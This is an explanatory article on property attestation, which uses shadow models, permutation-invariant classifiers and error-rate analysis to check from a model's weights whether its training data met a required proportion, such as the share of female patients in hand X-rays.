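# Testing whether a neural network's training data had a required property, and the error rates of such tests

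## What the verifier wants to know and the two ways to be wrong

Training examples leave traces in a neural network. A small research literature studies whether an outsider can use those traces to check a claim about the training data without seeing the data. The claim is usually about a proportion, such as the share of records that concern women. Because the evidence is indirect, the check sometimes gives the wrong answer, and much of the research is about how often it errs and in which direction.

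Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that estimates a patient's age from an X-ray of the hand. The hospital treats men and women in about equal numbers, so it wants proof that about half the patients in the training data were female. The developer will show the model's weights but not the medical records, which cost money to collect and which it may have no right to share. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) tested models of this kind on a collection of hand X-rays, with the share of female patients as the property.

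The developer is the *prover*, the party that trained the model and claims its training data had the required property. The hospital is the *verifier*, the party that decides whether to accept the claim, though a regulator could also be the verifier. The *training data* are the X-rays the network learned from, each with the patient's known age. The *weights* are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and after training they determine how the network turns an image into an estimate. Anyone who holds the weights has *white-box access*, which *Survey* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) defines as full access to a model's inputs, outputs, architecture and parameters. Someone with *black-box access*, such as a customer of an online service, can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

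The numbers that make up a trained network can reveal something about who was in the X-rays it was trained on. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) shows how this is possible with a toy example from a textbook. A small network learns to reproduce each of eight different inputs after passing it through three internal units. When the values of those units are rounded to 0 or 1 after training, each input has its own three-digit binary code. Anyone who inspects the network can count the codes and learn that it had eight distinct examples, though nobody designed it to record that. The share of women among thousands of X-rays has a much weaker effect on a network's numbers, and detecting it takes statistics.

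### A proportion, or one particular dataset

The hospital is asking about the composition of the training data. Testing whether the developer trained on one particular collection of X-rays, such as the archive of a clinic that never gave permission, is a different problem called *dataset inference*, and it needs its own methods. A test of the proportion of women cannot distinguish two developers' datasets if both are half women, even if they have no patients in common. And a model trained on the clinic's archive without permission could correctly pass the hospital's test if the archive happened to be balanced.

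In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) distinguish inferences about the training distribution from inferences about the training dataset. *Property inference*, which they prefer to call distribution inference, is about statistical properties of the source from which the developer drew the records. Membership inference is about the dataset, since it tries to establish whether a given record was in the training set.

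Strictly, then, the test gives evidence about the source, but the hospital cares about the actual records. The two differ little when the dataset is large. For example, a random sample of 1,000 patients from a half-female population will be between 47% and 53% women about 95% of the time.

### False accepts and false rejects

The test ends in a yes or a no, so it can go wrong in two ways. It can accept a model whose training data did not meet the requirement, and the hospital then buys a model that may work worse for patients who were underrepresented in that data. Or it can reject a model whose data met the requirement, and an honest developer loses the sale or has to pay for a more expensive check.

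The *false-accept rate* (FAR) is the share of non-compliant models that the test accepts. The *false-reject rate* (FRR) is the share of compliant models that the test rejects. The *true-accept rate* is 1 − FRR, and the *true-reject rate* is 1 − FAR. The two error rates have different denominators, and neither means much alone, since a test that accepts every model has an FRR of 0 but an FAR of 1.

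An experiment by Ateniese and colleagues supplies real counts. They tried to tell whether the makers of a speech recogniser had trained it only on speakers of Indian English. If a verifier had required that property, their results would look like this:

| Speakers in the training data | Test accepts | Test rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English only (compliant) | 220 | 22 | 242 |
| Other accents (non-compliant) | 72 | 702 | 774 |

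Each item in the table is the part of a recogniser that handles one speech sound, not a whole recogniser, but the error rates are calculated the same way. The FRR is 22/242, or 9.1%, and the FAR is 72/774, or 9.3%.

A verifier can usually lower one of these rates by moving the threshold for acceptance, but this raises the other. That makes two tests hard to compare, so researchers often quote the *equal-error rate* (EER), the value of FAR and FRR at the threshold where they are equal. Here the two rates are already nearly equal, so the EER is about 0.09. An EER of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, because a verifier who ignores the model and accepts with probability *q* has an FAR of *q* and an FRR of 1 − *q*, which are equal only when *q* is one half. Better evidence can lower both rates at once. When Ateniese and colleagues kept only the five speech sounds that differed most between accents,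 they were left with 8 errors in 314.

To judge how far to trust a pass, the hospital needs some idea of how common false claims are, as well as the two error rates. The test cannot provide this. In the table, 72 of the 292 items that the test accepted were non-compliant. That is about a quarter, despite an FAR of 9%, because non-compliant items outnumbered compliant ones by more than three to one. If nine in ten of the developers who approached the hospital had balanced data, the same error rates would leave only about 1% of the accepted models non-compliant.

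### From attack to attestation

Ateniese and colleagues presented their method as a way for one company to learn another's trade secrets, not as a tool for a verifier. If two speech recognisers use the same published algorithm and one works better, the difference probably lies in the training speech, and the product holds clues to it. Their attacker assembles many training sets, some with the property and some without, and trains a classifier on each. The attacker then trains one more classifier to tell the two groups of classifiers apart, and runs it on the rival's product. They said they were not concerned with the privacy of individual speakers. Even so, one property they mention as an example is the hospital's, a medical training set with equal numbers of males and females.

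Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*, extended the attack to neural networks in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Surveys now classify property inference as a privacy attack, alongside membership inference. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, doubts that it poses much of a privacy risk, since a general fact about a training set reveals hardly anything about any one person in it. The exception is data that come from one person or very few, such as the health readings on a single phone. If that is right, it suits the hospital well, because the fact that leaks is the one the developer wants to prove, and it exposes no patient.

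Duddu and colleagues adapted the attack to serve both sides. (A shortened version of their paper appeared in 2024 at ESORICS, a European conference on computer security.) In their procedure, which they call *property attestation*, a prover shows a verifier that a model or its training data has a stated property. The name comes from trusted computing, where a machine can prove that it meets a security requirement without disclosing exactly which software and hardware it runs. In the hospital's case, the patient records stay undisclosed.

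The change of purpose makes the statistical problem harder. The attacker in the standard set-up only has to choose between two known values. Suri and Evans write this down as a game, and one of their examples is a company's spam filter. A trainer tosses a coin and draws emails from a source in which either 80% or 50% have a negative tone, trains a filter on them and hands it over. The attacker, who knows both candidate figures, has to name the right one, perhaps in order to guess before the quarterly results whether the company is doing badly. Suri and Evans measure success by the attacker's *advantage*, which in the language of error rates is

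advantage = |true-accept rate − FAR| = |1 − FRR − FAR|.

Guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1. The counts in the accent table give about 0.82.

The hospital has no such pair of candidates. It has to separate a half-female training set from every other kind. A set with 40% women fails the requirement just as one with 80% does, but it looks much more like a set that passes. The early successes of property inference are therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can expect. Ateniese and colleagues used strongly biased training sets, and admitted that vendors would be unlikely to sell classifiers built on them. Suri and Evans note that most results before theirs also concerned widely different distributions. Duddu and colleagues, who did attempt the verifier's task, found their test least reliable when the required proportion was towards the middle of the range, as the hospital's is.

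Verification also differs from an attack in that the prover wants a particular answer, whereas the target of an attack does nothing. An honest developer therefore has a reason to hand over the weights, so white-box access becomes an ordinary condition of sale, even though it is a lot to assume for an attacker. But a dishonest developer has a reason to tamper with the weights first.

With this in mind Duddu and colleagues set four requirements for any attestation procedure:

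- **Confidential:** the verifier learns nothing further about the training data.
- **Effective:** false accepts and false rejects are both acceptably rare.
- **Robust:** false accepts stay rare even when the prover cheats. (False rejects do not come into it, since a cheating prover has no use for one.)
- **Efficient:** the computing time and the amount of data that the parties exchange are acceptable.

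Showing the records to the hospital would breach confidentiality. It would also be unreliable, because a developer could show a balanced set of records and train on a different one. An earlier audit by Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson tested specifically for departures from a 50-50 balance, but Duddu and colleagues judged it neither effective nor robust enough for attestation. Cryptographic proofs over hidden records avoid both kinds of error but require much more computation.

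Inference from the weights has its own confidentiality risk, because a hospital that holds the weights could use them for other attacks, including membership inference. Duddu and colleagues assume that the verifier is curious but honest and won't try such attacks. That seems fair for a regulator under a legal duty of secrecy, but it is a strong assumption for a buyer who might later compete with the developer.

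Some of the same researchers have since turned to protected hardware that certifies a computation as it runs. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, write that repurposed inference attacks do not meet the requirements of efficiency, scalability, versatility and security. Their assessment, made while proposing a rival method, is harsher than the one from 2023, when Duddu and colleagues rated the inference test efficient and, with a defence added, robust, but criticised its error rates. Protected hardware can certify a training run only if the developer used it during that run, so it can't help a hospital check a finished model that was trained without it.

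### The legal motive

A buyer can ask for any property it likes, but a regulator needs a legal basis. In Europe the main one is Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which covers the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the consolidated text, including the amendments of July 2026. Paragraph 3 requires training, validation and testing data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, with regard to the people on whom the system will be used. Developers may meet these conditions with a single data set or a combination, so a mostly male data set and a mostly female one could balance each other.

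The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would apply to the hospital's X-ray reader if it counts as high-risk.

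Article 10 prescribes no technical test. Duddu and colleagues noted in 2023 that the draft rules did not yet specify how to verify compliance, and the final text does not either. Technical standards may eventually do so, but they are late. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives their delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected. Article 10 also sets no numerical requirement. "Half female" is the hospital's own reading of what would represent its patients, and a clinic with different patients could reasonably require something else.

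## Stating the property and training the comparison models

The hospital must first turn "about half female" into a precise property that it can test. It names an attribute that every record either has or lacks (the patient is female) and a *required proportion*, the share of training records that must have it (0.5). It also lists the other proportions that a developer's data might have. For the hand X-rays, Duddu and colleagues used seven candidate proportions, from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. For models that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, they used eleven, from 0 to 1.

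A requirement can also cover several attributes together, such as sex and race, or the make-up of the records that share a label. *Laminator* (2024), which describes a hardware-based attestation system, lists both kinds. The second kind could matter to the hospital because if nearly all the female patients in a balanced training set were small children, the model might do badly on older girls, and a requirement about sex alone would not catch this problem. A verifier may also only want to know whether a group appears in the data at all. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats that as a special case, in which one of the two proportions being compared is zero.

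### Choosing the tolerance window

The hospital is unlikely to insist on exactly 50%, so it sets a *tolerance window*, the set of neighbouring proportions that it counts as meeting the requirement. Duddu and colleagues considered a narrow window, which held only the required proportion, and a wide one, which added the next candidate on each side. For a requirement of 0.5, the wide window held 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

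Their verifier chooses the window width before it sees any prover's model. It builds a test for each width, tries both on models trained on data it has set aside, and compares how well they separate compliant models from non-compliant ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen compliant model ranks above a randomly chosen non-compliant one, and they counted a score of 0.85 or more as good. For the X-rays they chose the wide window throughout, which raised the score for a half-female requirement from 0.80 to 0.86. For the census data they kept the narrow window for required proportions of 0 and 1 and used the wide one for those in between.

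This finds the window that is easiest to test, which may not be the one the hospital needs. A developer whose training set has 40% women now passes, correctly under the new definition. If the hospital could only tolerate 45% to 55%, it would have to train on more closely spaced candidates, which are harder to tell apart. The hospital should also decide in advance whether a training set with 35% women complies, since that lies between the last proportion that counts as compliant and the first that doesn't.

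### Training the shadow models

The hospital needs its own X-rays from the same population as the developer's, with each patient's sex and age. It sets some aside to check the finished test. For each candidate proportion, it draws a sample from the rest and trains a network on it, many times over. These networks are *shadow models*, which a verifier trains on data of known composition for comparison. The hospital then uses them to train an *attestation classifier*, which takes a model's weights as input and outputs a score for whether its training data met the requirement.

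The tester needs many shadow models because training starts from random weights. Two networks trained on the same X-rays end up with different weights, and the classifier has to learn which differences correlate with the proportion of women and which are due to chance. Suri and Evans trained 800 models per proportion for the tester, and another 1,000 per proportion to stand in for the models under test.

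Duddu and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow models in only 173 minutes for the X-rays and 50 minutes for the census data, using a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. But their X-ray models were small networks on top of an existing image network, which they did not retrain. If the developer had trained a large image network from scratch, the hospital would have to train hundreds of such networks from scratch too. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) lets shadow models share components, which cut the training time for one census test from 12.8 hours to 0.9 hours with little change in accuracy.

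Shadow models should resemble the model under test in everything except the composition of their data. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, assume that an attacker knows the target model's architecture and settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. A developer who wants to make a sale can disclose these details.

The same method works for language models fine-tuned on specialised text. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around a medical chat dataset, where the properties to infer include patient demographics and disease prevalence. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a version in which the tester fine-tunes shadow models on datasets with controlled proportions and compares statistics of their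 outputs.

### The formal game

Suri and Evans's guessing game, with its coin toss and its two sets of emails, has a formal version that most later work uses. Let *D* be a distribution of records and labels that both sides know, such as hand X-rays with ages. Let *G*₀ and *G*₁ be two transformations of *D*, for instance one that makes it 50% female and one that makes it 80% female. The game then runs as follows:

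1. The trainer picks *b* = 0 or *b* = 1 with equal probability.
2. The trainer draws a dataset *S* from *G*_b(*D*).
3. The trainer trains a model *M* on *S* and hands it over.
4. The tester applies some procedure *H* to the model and announces a guess, *b̂* = *H*(*M*).

In this notation the tester's advantage, the gap between the true-accept rate and the FAR, becomes

Adv = |Pr(*b̂* = 1 given *b* = 1) − Pr(*b̂* = 1 given *b* = 0)|.

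Many papers instead report *distinguishing accuracy*, how often a test correctly identifies which of two candidate proportions a model was trained on. Guessing gives 50%. *SoK* (2022), a survey that puts privacy attacks into a common notation, defines the advantage as 2 × accuracy − 1 when the two proportions are equally likely. An accuracy of 75% is then an advantage of 0.5.

The survey also notes that one could write the game with two arbitrary distributions instead of two transformations of *D*. Suri and Evans chose transformations to stress that both datasets come from the same source. If the half-female X-rays came from one clinic and the 80% female ones from another, a classifier could win the game by recognising each clinic's scanner.

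A proportion enters the game as a mixture. Write *p*(*x* | 1) for the distribution of female patients' records and *p*(*x* | 0) for that of male patients' records. The transformed distribution with a proportion α of women is then

ρ_α(*x*) = α · *p*(*x* | 1) + (1 − α) · *p*(*x* | 0).

Only the proportions of female and male patients change. The female patients in a 20% sample come from the same distribution as those in an 80% sample, but there are fewer of them. The tester imitates this by resampling, drawing female and male records separately in the numbers each proportion requires.

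The game also works for properties of a whole dataset that are not shares of records. One of Suri and Evans's datasets is a network of computer science papers linked by citations, from which a model learns to predict each paper's subject. A paper's *degree* is its number of links, and the property is the average degree over the network. The tester produces networks with averages from 9 to 17 by deleting papers with many links or papers with few, and uses two of those averages as *G*₀ and *G*₁.

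Suri and Evans acknowledge that the game is limited to comparing two distributions that the tester has to specify in advance, and that it does not directly cover a tester who estimates the proportion outright. To fit the game to the hospital's question, Duddu and colleagues pool the candidates into two groups, inside and outside the window. The false-accept rate is then an average over the non-compliant proportions the verifier included, and a developer with 30% women will probably be falsely accepted more often than that average.

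### Ruling out other explanations

A classifier trained on shadow models will use any difference that helps it tell the two groups apart, even one unrelated to women. Suri and Evans therefore controlled for three things.

The tester and the trainer shared no records, because a real verifier would not have the prover's records and because the classifier could otherwise pick up traces of particular records from its training. Suri and Evans divided each dataset between the two, and split the citation network by year of publication.

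They also kept the training sets the same size for every proportion. If a tester with 1,000 female and 1,000 male patients makes an 80% female set by discarding men, only 1,250 records remain, compared with 2,000 in the balanced set. The classifier may then learn to detect the smaller training set instead of the sex ratio. The tester's and trainer's datasets could differ in size. For the X-rays, the tester had 1,800 records and the trainer had 3,600, yet sex ratios were easier to detect there than in any of their other data.

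The third control was the balance of labels. If 10% of the women in a census and 30% of the men had high incomes, a sample with 38% women would contain about 22% high earners, and one with 65% women only 17%. A model trained to predict income would reflect that difference, so the classifier could succeed by detecting only the share of high earners. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*, a shorter version of the same work, explain that they divided the records by both attribute and label, so that changing one ratio left the others unchanged. For the X-rays, they turned age into a yes-or-no label with a cut-off at 132 months, which put about half the patients on each side.

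These precautions greatly weakened a well-known result. Ganju and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy in distinguishing models trained on census data with 38% women from those trained on census data with 65% women. Suri and Evans closely reproduced that figure with the original set-up, in which the two sides shared data and the dataset size and label balance could vary with the proportion of women. With the controls, the same kind of classifier reached only 62% accuracy, so its advantage fell from 0.94 to 0.24.

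Suri and Evans conclude that the earlier classifier had mostly been detecting other differences between the datasets. That is the most likely explanation, but they applied the controls together, so their comparison can't show which one mattered most. The shorter version also mentions that the new procedure adds randomness, which by itself makes classification harder. The lower figure is the relevant one for a verifier in either case, because every real test will involve unfamiliar records and random variation. Even with the controls, accuracy at telling a training set with no white people from one that was 87% white stayed at 99.9%.

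Shared data had an even greater effect in an experiment on computer networks. The models learned to detect machines in a botnet, a group of hijacked computers, that communicated through a system called Chord. The property was the computer network's average clustering coefficient, a measure of how often two neighbours of a machine are also linked to each other. Suri and Evans compared networks below 0.0061 with networks above 0.0071. When both sides drew their networks from the same pool, a classifier trained on only ten models was almost always right. Without shared data, its accuracy fell to about 51%. A much simpler test, which checks whether the model performs better on one kind of network or the other, still reached 63%, so the models probably retained some information about the property that the trained classifier missed.

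Real developers don't control the size and label balance of their training sets to suit the hospital's test. The hospital can ask for both and build its shadow models to match, but it would then rely on more claims that it cannot check.

### When the verifier's data run short

Resampling to extreme proportions discards many records. Suri and Evans stopped the X-ray candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 because more extreme proportions left datasets too small to train a useful model. The label control shrinks the datasets further. If half of each sex must be above the age cut-off, older female patients must make up 40% of a sample that is 80% female. A verifier with only 300 such patients can make a sample of at most 750, however many other records it has. Every proportion needs the same sample size, so the scarcest group limits the sample size for all of them.

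The hospital's classifier will therefore have no examples of nearly all-male training sets. It may well reject a model built from one, since it has learned to reject 20%, but the measured error rates do not cover that case.

A harder problem is that the verifier may not have suitable data. Suri and Evans gave the tester and the trainer separate parts of the same public dataset, and Duddu and colleagues assumed that the prover and verifier both know the underlying distribution. Their error rates therefore apply when the verifier's data matches the prover's about as closely as possible. A hospital's archive may come from different scanners and from patients with a different mix of ages, and a regulator may have no X-rays.

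Borrowing a sample from the developer would not solve this. It would expose patient records, the developer could choose which records to send, and any that had been in the training set would recreate the overlap. Stock and colleagues mention that an attacker without data can sometimes reconstruct information about the training data from the model, but a verifier who did that would breach the confidentiality that attestation is supposed to protect.

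### What counts as the proportion when records have weights

So far the proportion has been a simple count, but developers often correct an unbalanced dataset during training. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, describe the two usual methods. *Reweighting* multiplies each record's contribution to the training error by its group's desired proportion divided by the actual one. If a developer has 200 female and 800 male patients and wants the groups to count equally, each female patient counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each male patient 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, so each group has a total weight of 500. *Resampling* changes how often training uses each group, in this case by picking a female patient half the time. On average, both methods give the training error of a half-female dataset, although the file is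 still 20% female.

Resampling and reweighting can still produce different networks. Training proceeds in small steps, each based on a few records, and with reweighting the female patients turn up rarely but cause large steps. An and colleagues built a simple example with a better and a worse solution. The group that favoured the better one made up 60% of the population but only 10% of the data. Reweighted training could start next to the better solution and end up at the worse one, while resampled training stayed near the better one.

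In large networks, importance weights may have little effect by the end of training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights as lopsided as 256 to 1. The weighting had a strong effect early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Removing some of the cat or dog images did change the finished network's predictions, and weighting the remaining images to compensate did not restore the balance. This is probably because a large network can fit every training example, so it no longer has to trade errors on one group against errors on another.

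Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, found a similar pattern with handwritten digits, two common in the training data and two rare. With ordinary training, the network learned to tell the rare digits apart only at step 183, whereas with reweighting it had learned all four digits by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods eventually reach the same predictions.

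If this carries over to the hospital's case, a large network trained for a long time on the reweighted X-rays would look like a 20% female model, and one whose training stopped early might look more balanced. There are two reasons for doubt. First, Byrd and Lipton found that some common techniques, including a penalty on large weights, preserve part of the effect of reweighting, and Duddu and colleagues used such a penalty in their own X-ray models. Second, the experiments with animals and digits weighted examples by the label the network had to predict, whereas the hospital's weights depend on the patient's sex. The evidence on reweighting groups of that kind is mixed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites one study in which discarding majority records helped the minority and reweighting failed, and another in which both did well on common benchmarks. None of these studies ran a property test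 on the reweighted models.

The hospital should therefore ask how the developer weighted or resampled the records, and train its shadow models in the same way. It also has to say whether it is counting records or distinct patients. Article 10 of the EU AI Act places its conditions on the data sets, which suggests counting records. There is a medical reason to go further and count distinct patients, because giving the records of 200 female patients extra weight, or copying them, still leaves the network with only 200 female patients' hands to learn from.

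## Reading the proportion from the weights

Once the hospital has its shadow models, it needs a way to judge the share of women in the training data from a network's weights. This proportion affects the weights only because training on a different mix of patients produces a different fit, and no single weight records the share.

### Why the weights depend on the proportion

In *Distribution inference risks* (2022), Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues traced the effect to three causes. The correct answer for a given input may change with the proportion, the model may be unable to fit the correct answers, and the training data are finite. They used small linear-regression examples to prove that each cause can produce the effect on its own.

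A network learns to approximate the expected label for each input, written E[*Y* | *X*]. In the hospital's case, *X* is the X-ray and *Y* is whether the patient is older than 132 months. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so when a girl's hand and a boy's hand look equally mature, the girl is usually younger. Suppose a certain kind of X-ray is equally common in both sexes, and the patient is over the cut-off with probability 0.4 if female and 0.8 if male. A network trained on half-female data should output 0.6 for it. One trained on 80% female data should output 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. The two networks have to give different outputs for the same image, so their weights must differ too.

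This cannot happen when sex is one of the model's inputs, as it is in the census data. Hartmann and colleagues show that the proportion α then cancels out. For a woman's record *x* and a label *y*,

P(*y* | *x*) = α · *p*(*x*, *y* | 1) / (α · *p*(*x* | 1)) = *p*(*x*, *y* | 1) / *p*(*x* | 1).

Adding women's records to the training data changes how often the network trains on them, but not the correct answer for each one. So a model that had learned every correct answer would contain no information about the proportion of women.

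One reason real models are imperfect is a wrong *inductive bias*, meaning that the assumptions built into the architecture or training method don't match the data. In the linear-regression example, suppose a line that must pass through zero is fitted to data that follow *y* = *x* + 1, plus noise. The best slope is about 2 if the inputs cluster near 1, and about 1.1 if they cluster near 10. The slope depends on where the inputs lie even though the true relation is the same, and collecting more data doesn't remove this dependence. Likewise, an income model too simple to fit both men and women well would fit whichever group supplied more records more closely.

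The other reason is chance. In ordinary linear regression, the variance of the estimated slope is about σ²/(*n* · *s*²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, *n* the number of records and *s*² the variance of the inputs. The slope is therefore less stable when the inputs are close together, so an extreme slope is evidence that they were. Similarly, a training set with 200 women determines the weights that matter for women less precisely than one with 500. This effect shrinks as the training set grows.

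Hartmann and colleagues then tested neural networks on synthetic data, using Ganju and colleagues' weight-based method. When the correct answers differed between the two distributions, the test did better on models that fitted their data more closely. When only the inputs differed, estimates of the property generally improved as the models' fit got worse, but the estimates got worse as the training set grew from 512 to 2,048 records.

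If real data behave the same way, a better age model should make the hospital's test easier. A test on census-type data, by contrast, relies on the model's flaws, so it becomes harder as the developer collects more records and fits them better. This difference may also help explain why Suri and Evans found the share of women so much easier to detect in the X-ray models than in the census models. It can't be the whole explanation, because sex was not an input to their models of face photographs either, and those revealed little. Suri and Evans say they do not understand why the X-ray models leak so much.

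### A classifier that ignores the order of the neurons

An ordinary classifier trained on shadow models' weights, with each model's weights written out as one long list, makes a poor attestation classifier because the order of the list is partly arbitrary. A *neuron*, one of the units that make up a layer, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives the same inputs and feeds every neuron in the next layer. Swapping two neurons in such a layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore changes the order of the list without changing what the network computes.

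For example, a layer might have two neurons. The first has incoming weights (1, 2) and an outgoing weight of 2, the second has incoming weights (3, −1) and an outgoing weight of 5, and both biases are zero. Each neuron passes on a positive total unchanged. For the input (1, 1), the totals are 3 and 2, so the output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 16. Swapping the neurons gives 5 × 2 + 2 × 3, which is also 16. But the swap changes the list of incoming weights from (1, 2, 3, −1) to (3, −1, 1, 2), so a classifier that relied on the first number would get 1 before the swap and 3 after it.

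The *k* neurons in a layer can be arranged in *k*! orders. The X-ray models that Duddu and colleagues tested had 128 neurons in the first layer they trained, which gives more than 10²¹⁵ orders. Stock and colleagues point out that separately trained shadow models will most likely have their neurons in different orders. An ordinary classifier would therefore have to recognise the same pattern in a different place each time.

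Ganju and colleagues solved this by treating the neurons of a layer as a set. Their *permutation-invariant* classifier, one whose result does not depend on order, applies the same function φ to every neuron in a layer and adds up the results:

*L* = φ(*w*₁) + φ(*w*₂) + … + φ(*w*ₖ).

Here *w*ⱼ stands for the incoming weights and bias of neuron *j*, and *L* is a summary of the layer. Each layer has its own φ, and another function ρ combines the summaries of all *n* layers into the final score:

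score = ρ(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ).

Both φ and ρ are small neural networks, which the hospital would train together on its shadow models. In the two-neuron example, suppose φ(*w*) squares the first weight and then adds the second. The neurons then contribute 1 + 2 = 3 and 9 − 1 = 8, so *L* is 11 whichever neuron comes first. In practice, φ produces many numbers for each neuron, so the sum loses less information.

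The sum makes the result independent only of the order of a layer's own neurons. Swapping two neurons in the first layer also swaps two weights in every second-layer neuron, which can change the output of the second layer's φ. A verifier who reads only the first layer avoids this problem.

The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) reports that the design is 27 to 30 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary classifier and needs far fewer parameters, since it uses one φ for a whole layer. The accuracy gains come from Ganju and colleagues' experiments, which lacked the controls that Suri and Evans later introduced, so they are better evidence that the design helps than of how much it helps.

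Suri and Evans extended the design to convolutional layers, which many image networks use. Such a layer slides small grids of weights across the image, and each set of grids produces one output channel, a map of where some pattern occurs. A weight's position in its grid matters, because moving it would change the pattern, but the output channels are interchangeable, as neurons are. Suri and Evans therefore put all the weights that produce one output channel into a single row and treated the row as a neuron. A layer with 3 × 3 grids, three input colours and 16 output channels becomes 16 rows of 27 weights. This let them test eight-layer networks trained from scratch on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

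### Which layers to read

Duddu and colleagues gave their attestation classifier only the first layer's weights, relying on Suri and Evans's finding that this layer reveals more about the training distribution than later ones do. The evidence is strong for the X-rays. With only 20 shadow models, a classifier using the first layer averaged 75% accuracy, against 54% for one using the whole network, and the other layers on their own gave nearly random results. The full classifier needed hundreds of shadow models to match the first-layer classifier, because it had many more weights to learn from and most of them were useless.

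In these X-ray models, the "first layer" is the first one above a pretrained image network, whose weights did not change during training and so contain no information about the patients. The finding may not apply to a network that the developer trained from scratch.

For CelebA, the best layers to read depended on the property. Suri and Evans compared classifiers by *effective sample size*, the number of records drawn directly from the training distribution that would allow equally accurate guesses. For the share of women in a smile detector's training data, the convolutional layers gave 0.24, the fully connected layers at the end gave 0.05, and all the layers together gave 0.32. For the share of older people in the training data of a model that predicted gender, the fully connected layers gave the highest figure, 0.12, and all the layers together gave 0.07. Early layers usually respond to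 simple visual patterns and later ones to more abstract features, so a property may show up at the depth where the network processes that kind of feature. All these figures are far below one record, so even the best choice of layers gave a weak test.

A verifier can look for the informative layers before training the full classifier. For each layer, Suri and Evans searched for an input that activated very different numbers of neurons in the two groups of shadow models, then measured how accurately that number separated the groups. This took as few as 20 models. For the share of women in CelebA, the accuracy fell from 89% at the first layer to 63% at the seventh, while for age it peaked at the fifth. But the method failed on the citation network, where it picked the third layer even though a classifier trained on that layer did much worse. The hospital should therefore confirm any such ranking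 on shadow models it has set aside.

### A yes-or-no answer or an estimate

Duddu and colleagues trained their classifier to say whether a model was inside or outside the tolerance window. The alternative is to estimate α itself by regression. Suri and Evans kept the permutation-invariant design but trained it on models from the whole range of proportions to minimise the squared difference between the estimated and true proportions. They also tested it on models with proportions halfway between those used in training, such as 0.45, to confirm that it had learned a trend and not just a set of known values.

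The formal game needs a small change to cover this. In Hartmann and colleagues' version the trainer draws the proportion *r* at random from 0 to 1, and the tester announces an estimate *r̂*. Without looking at the model, the tester's best guess is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 on average. The advantage is the improvement on that:

Adv = 0.25 − E|*r* − *r̂*|.

Suri and Evans report the mean squared error instead. The table also gives the error from guessing 0.5 every time, which is smaller for the X-rays because their proportions ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8. The last two columns compare effective sample sizes for the task of choosing between two proportions.

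| Property | Mean squared error of regression | Error from guessing 0.5 | Sample size, yes-or-no classifier | Sample size, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, share of women | 0.001 | 0.04 | 6.2 | 15 |
| CelebA, share of women | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| CelebA, share of older people | 0.047 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Census, share of women | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Census, share of white people | 0.091 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

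For the X-rays, a mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about three percentage points. The typical error for the share of women in the census is about 23 points. Most of those estimates fell between 0.2 and 0.6, partly because the regression tends to shift estimates towards 0.5. For race, the estimates were hardly better than guessing.

An effective sample size also makes these errors easier to judge. Someone who could draw *n* records from the training distribution and count the women would have an expected squared error of α(1 − α)/*n*. Setting this equal to the regression's squared error ω gives

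*n*_leaked = α(1 − α)/ω.

When the true proportion α is 0.5, a squared error of 0.001 is equivalent to estimating the proportion from a random sample of 250 records. Suri and Evans report that the equivalent sample size, averaged over the proportions, is 269 records for the X-rays and 8.8 for the share of women in the census.

They also used the regression to choose between two candidate proportions, picking whichever was closer to its estimate. They report that this nearly doubled the effective sample size in most settings. The improvement was largest for the X-rays, where accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the share of women in CelebA. They argue that the regression does better because it is trained on the whole range of proportions and has to learn how the weights change with α, while a classifier trained on only two proportions can rely on any signal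 that happens to separate them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the regression also had many more shadow models to learn from. Outside the X-rays, the effective sample size was still below one record after doubling.

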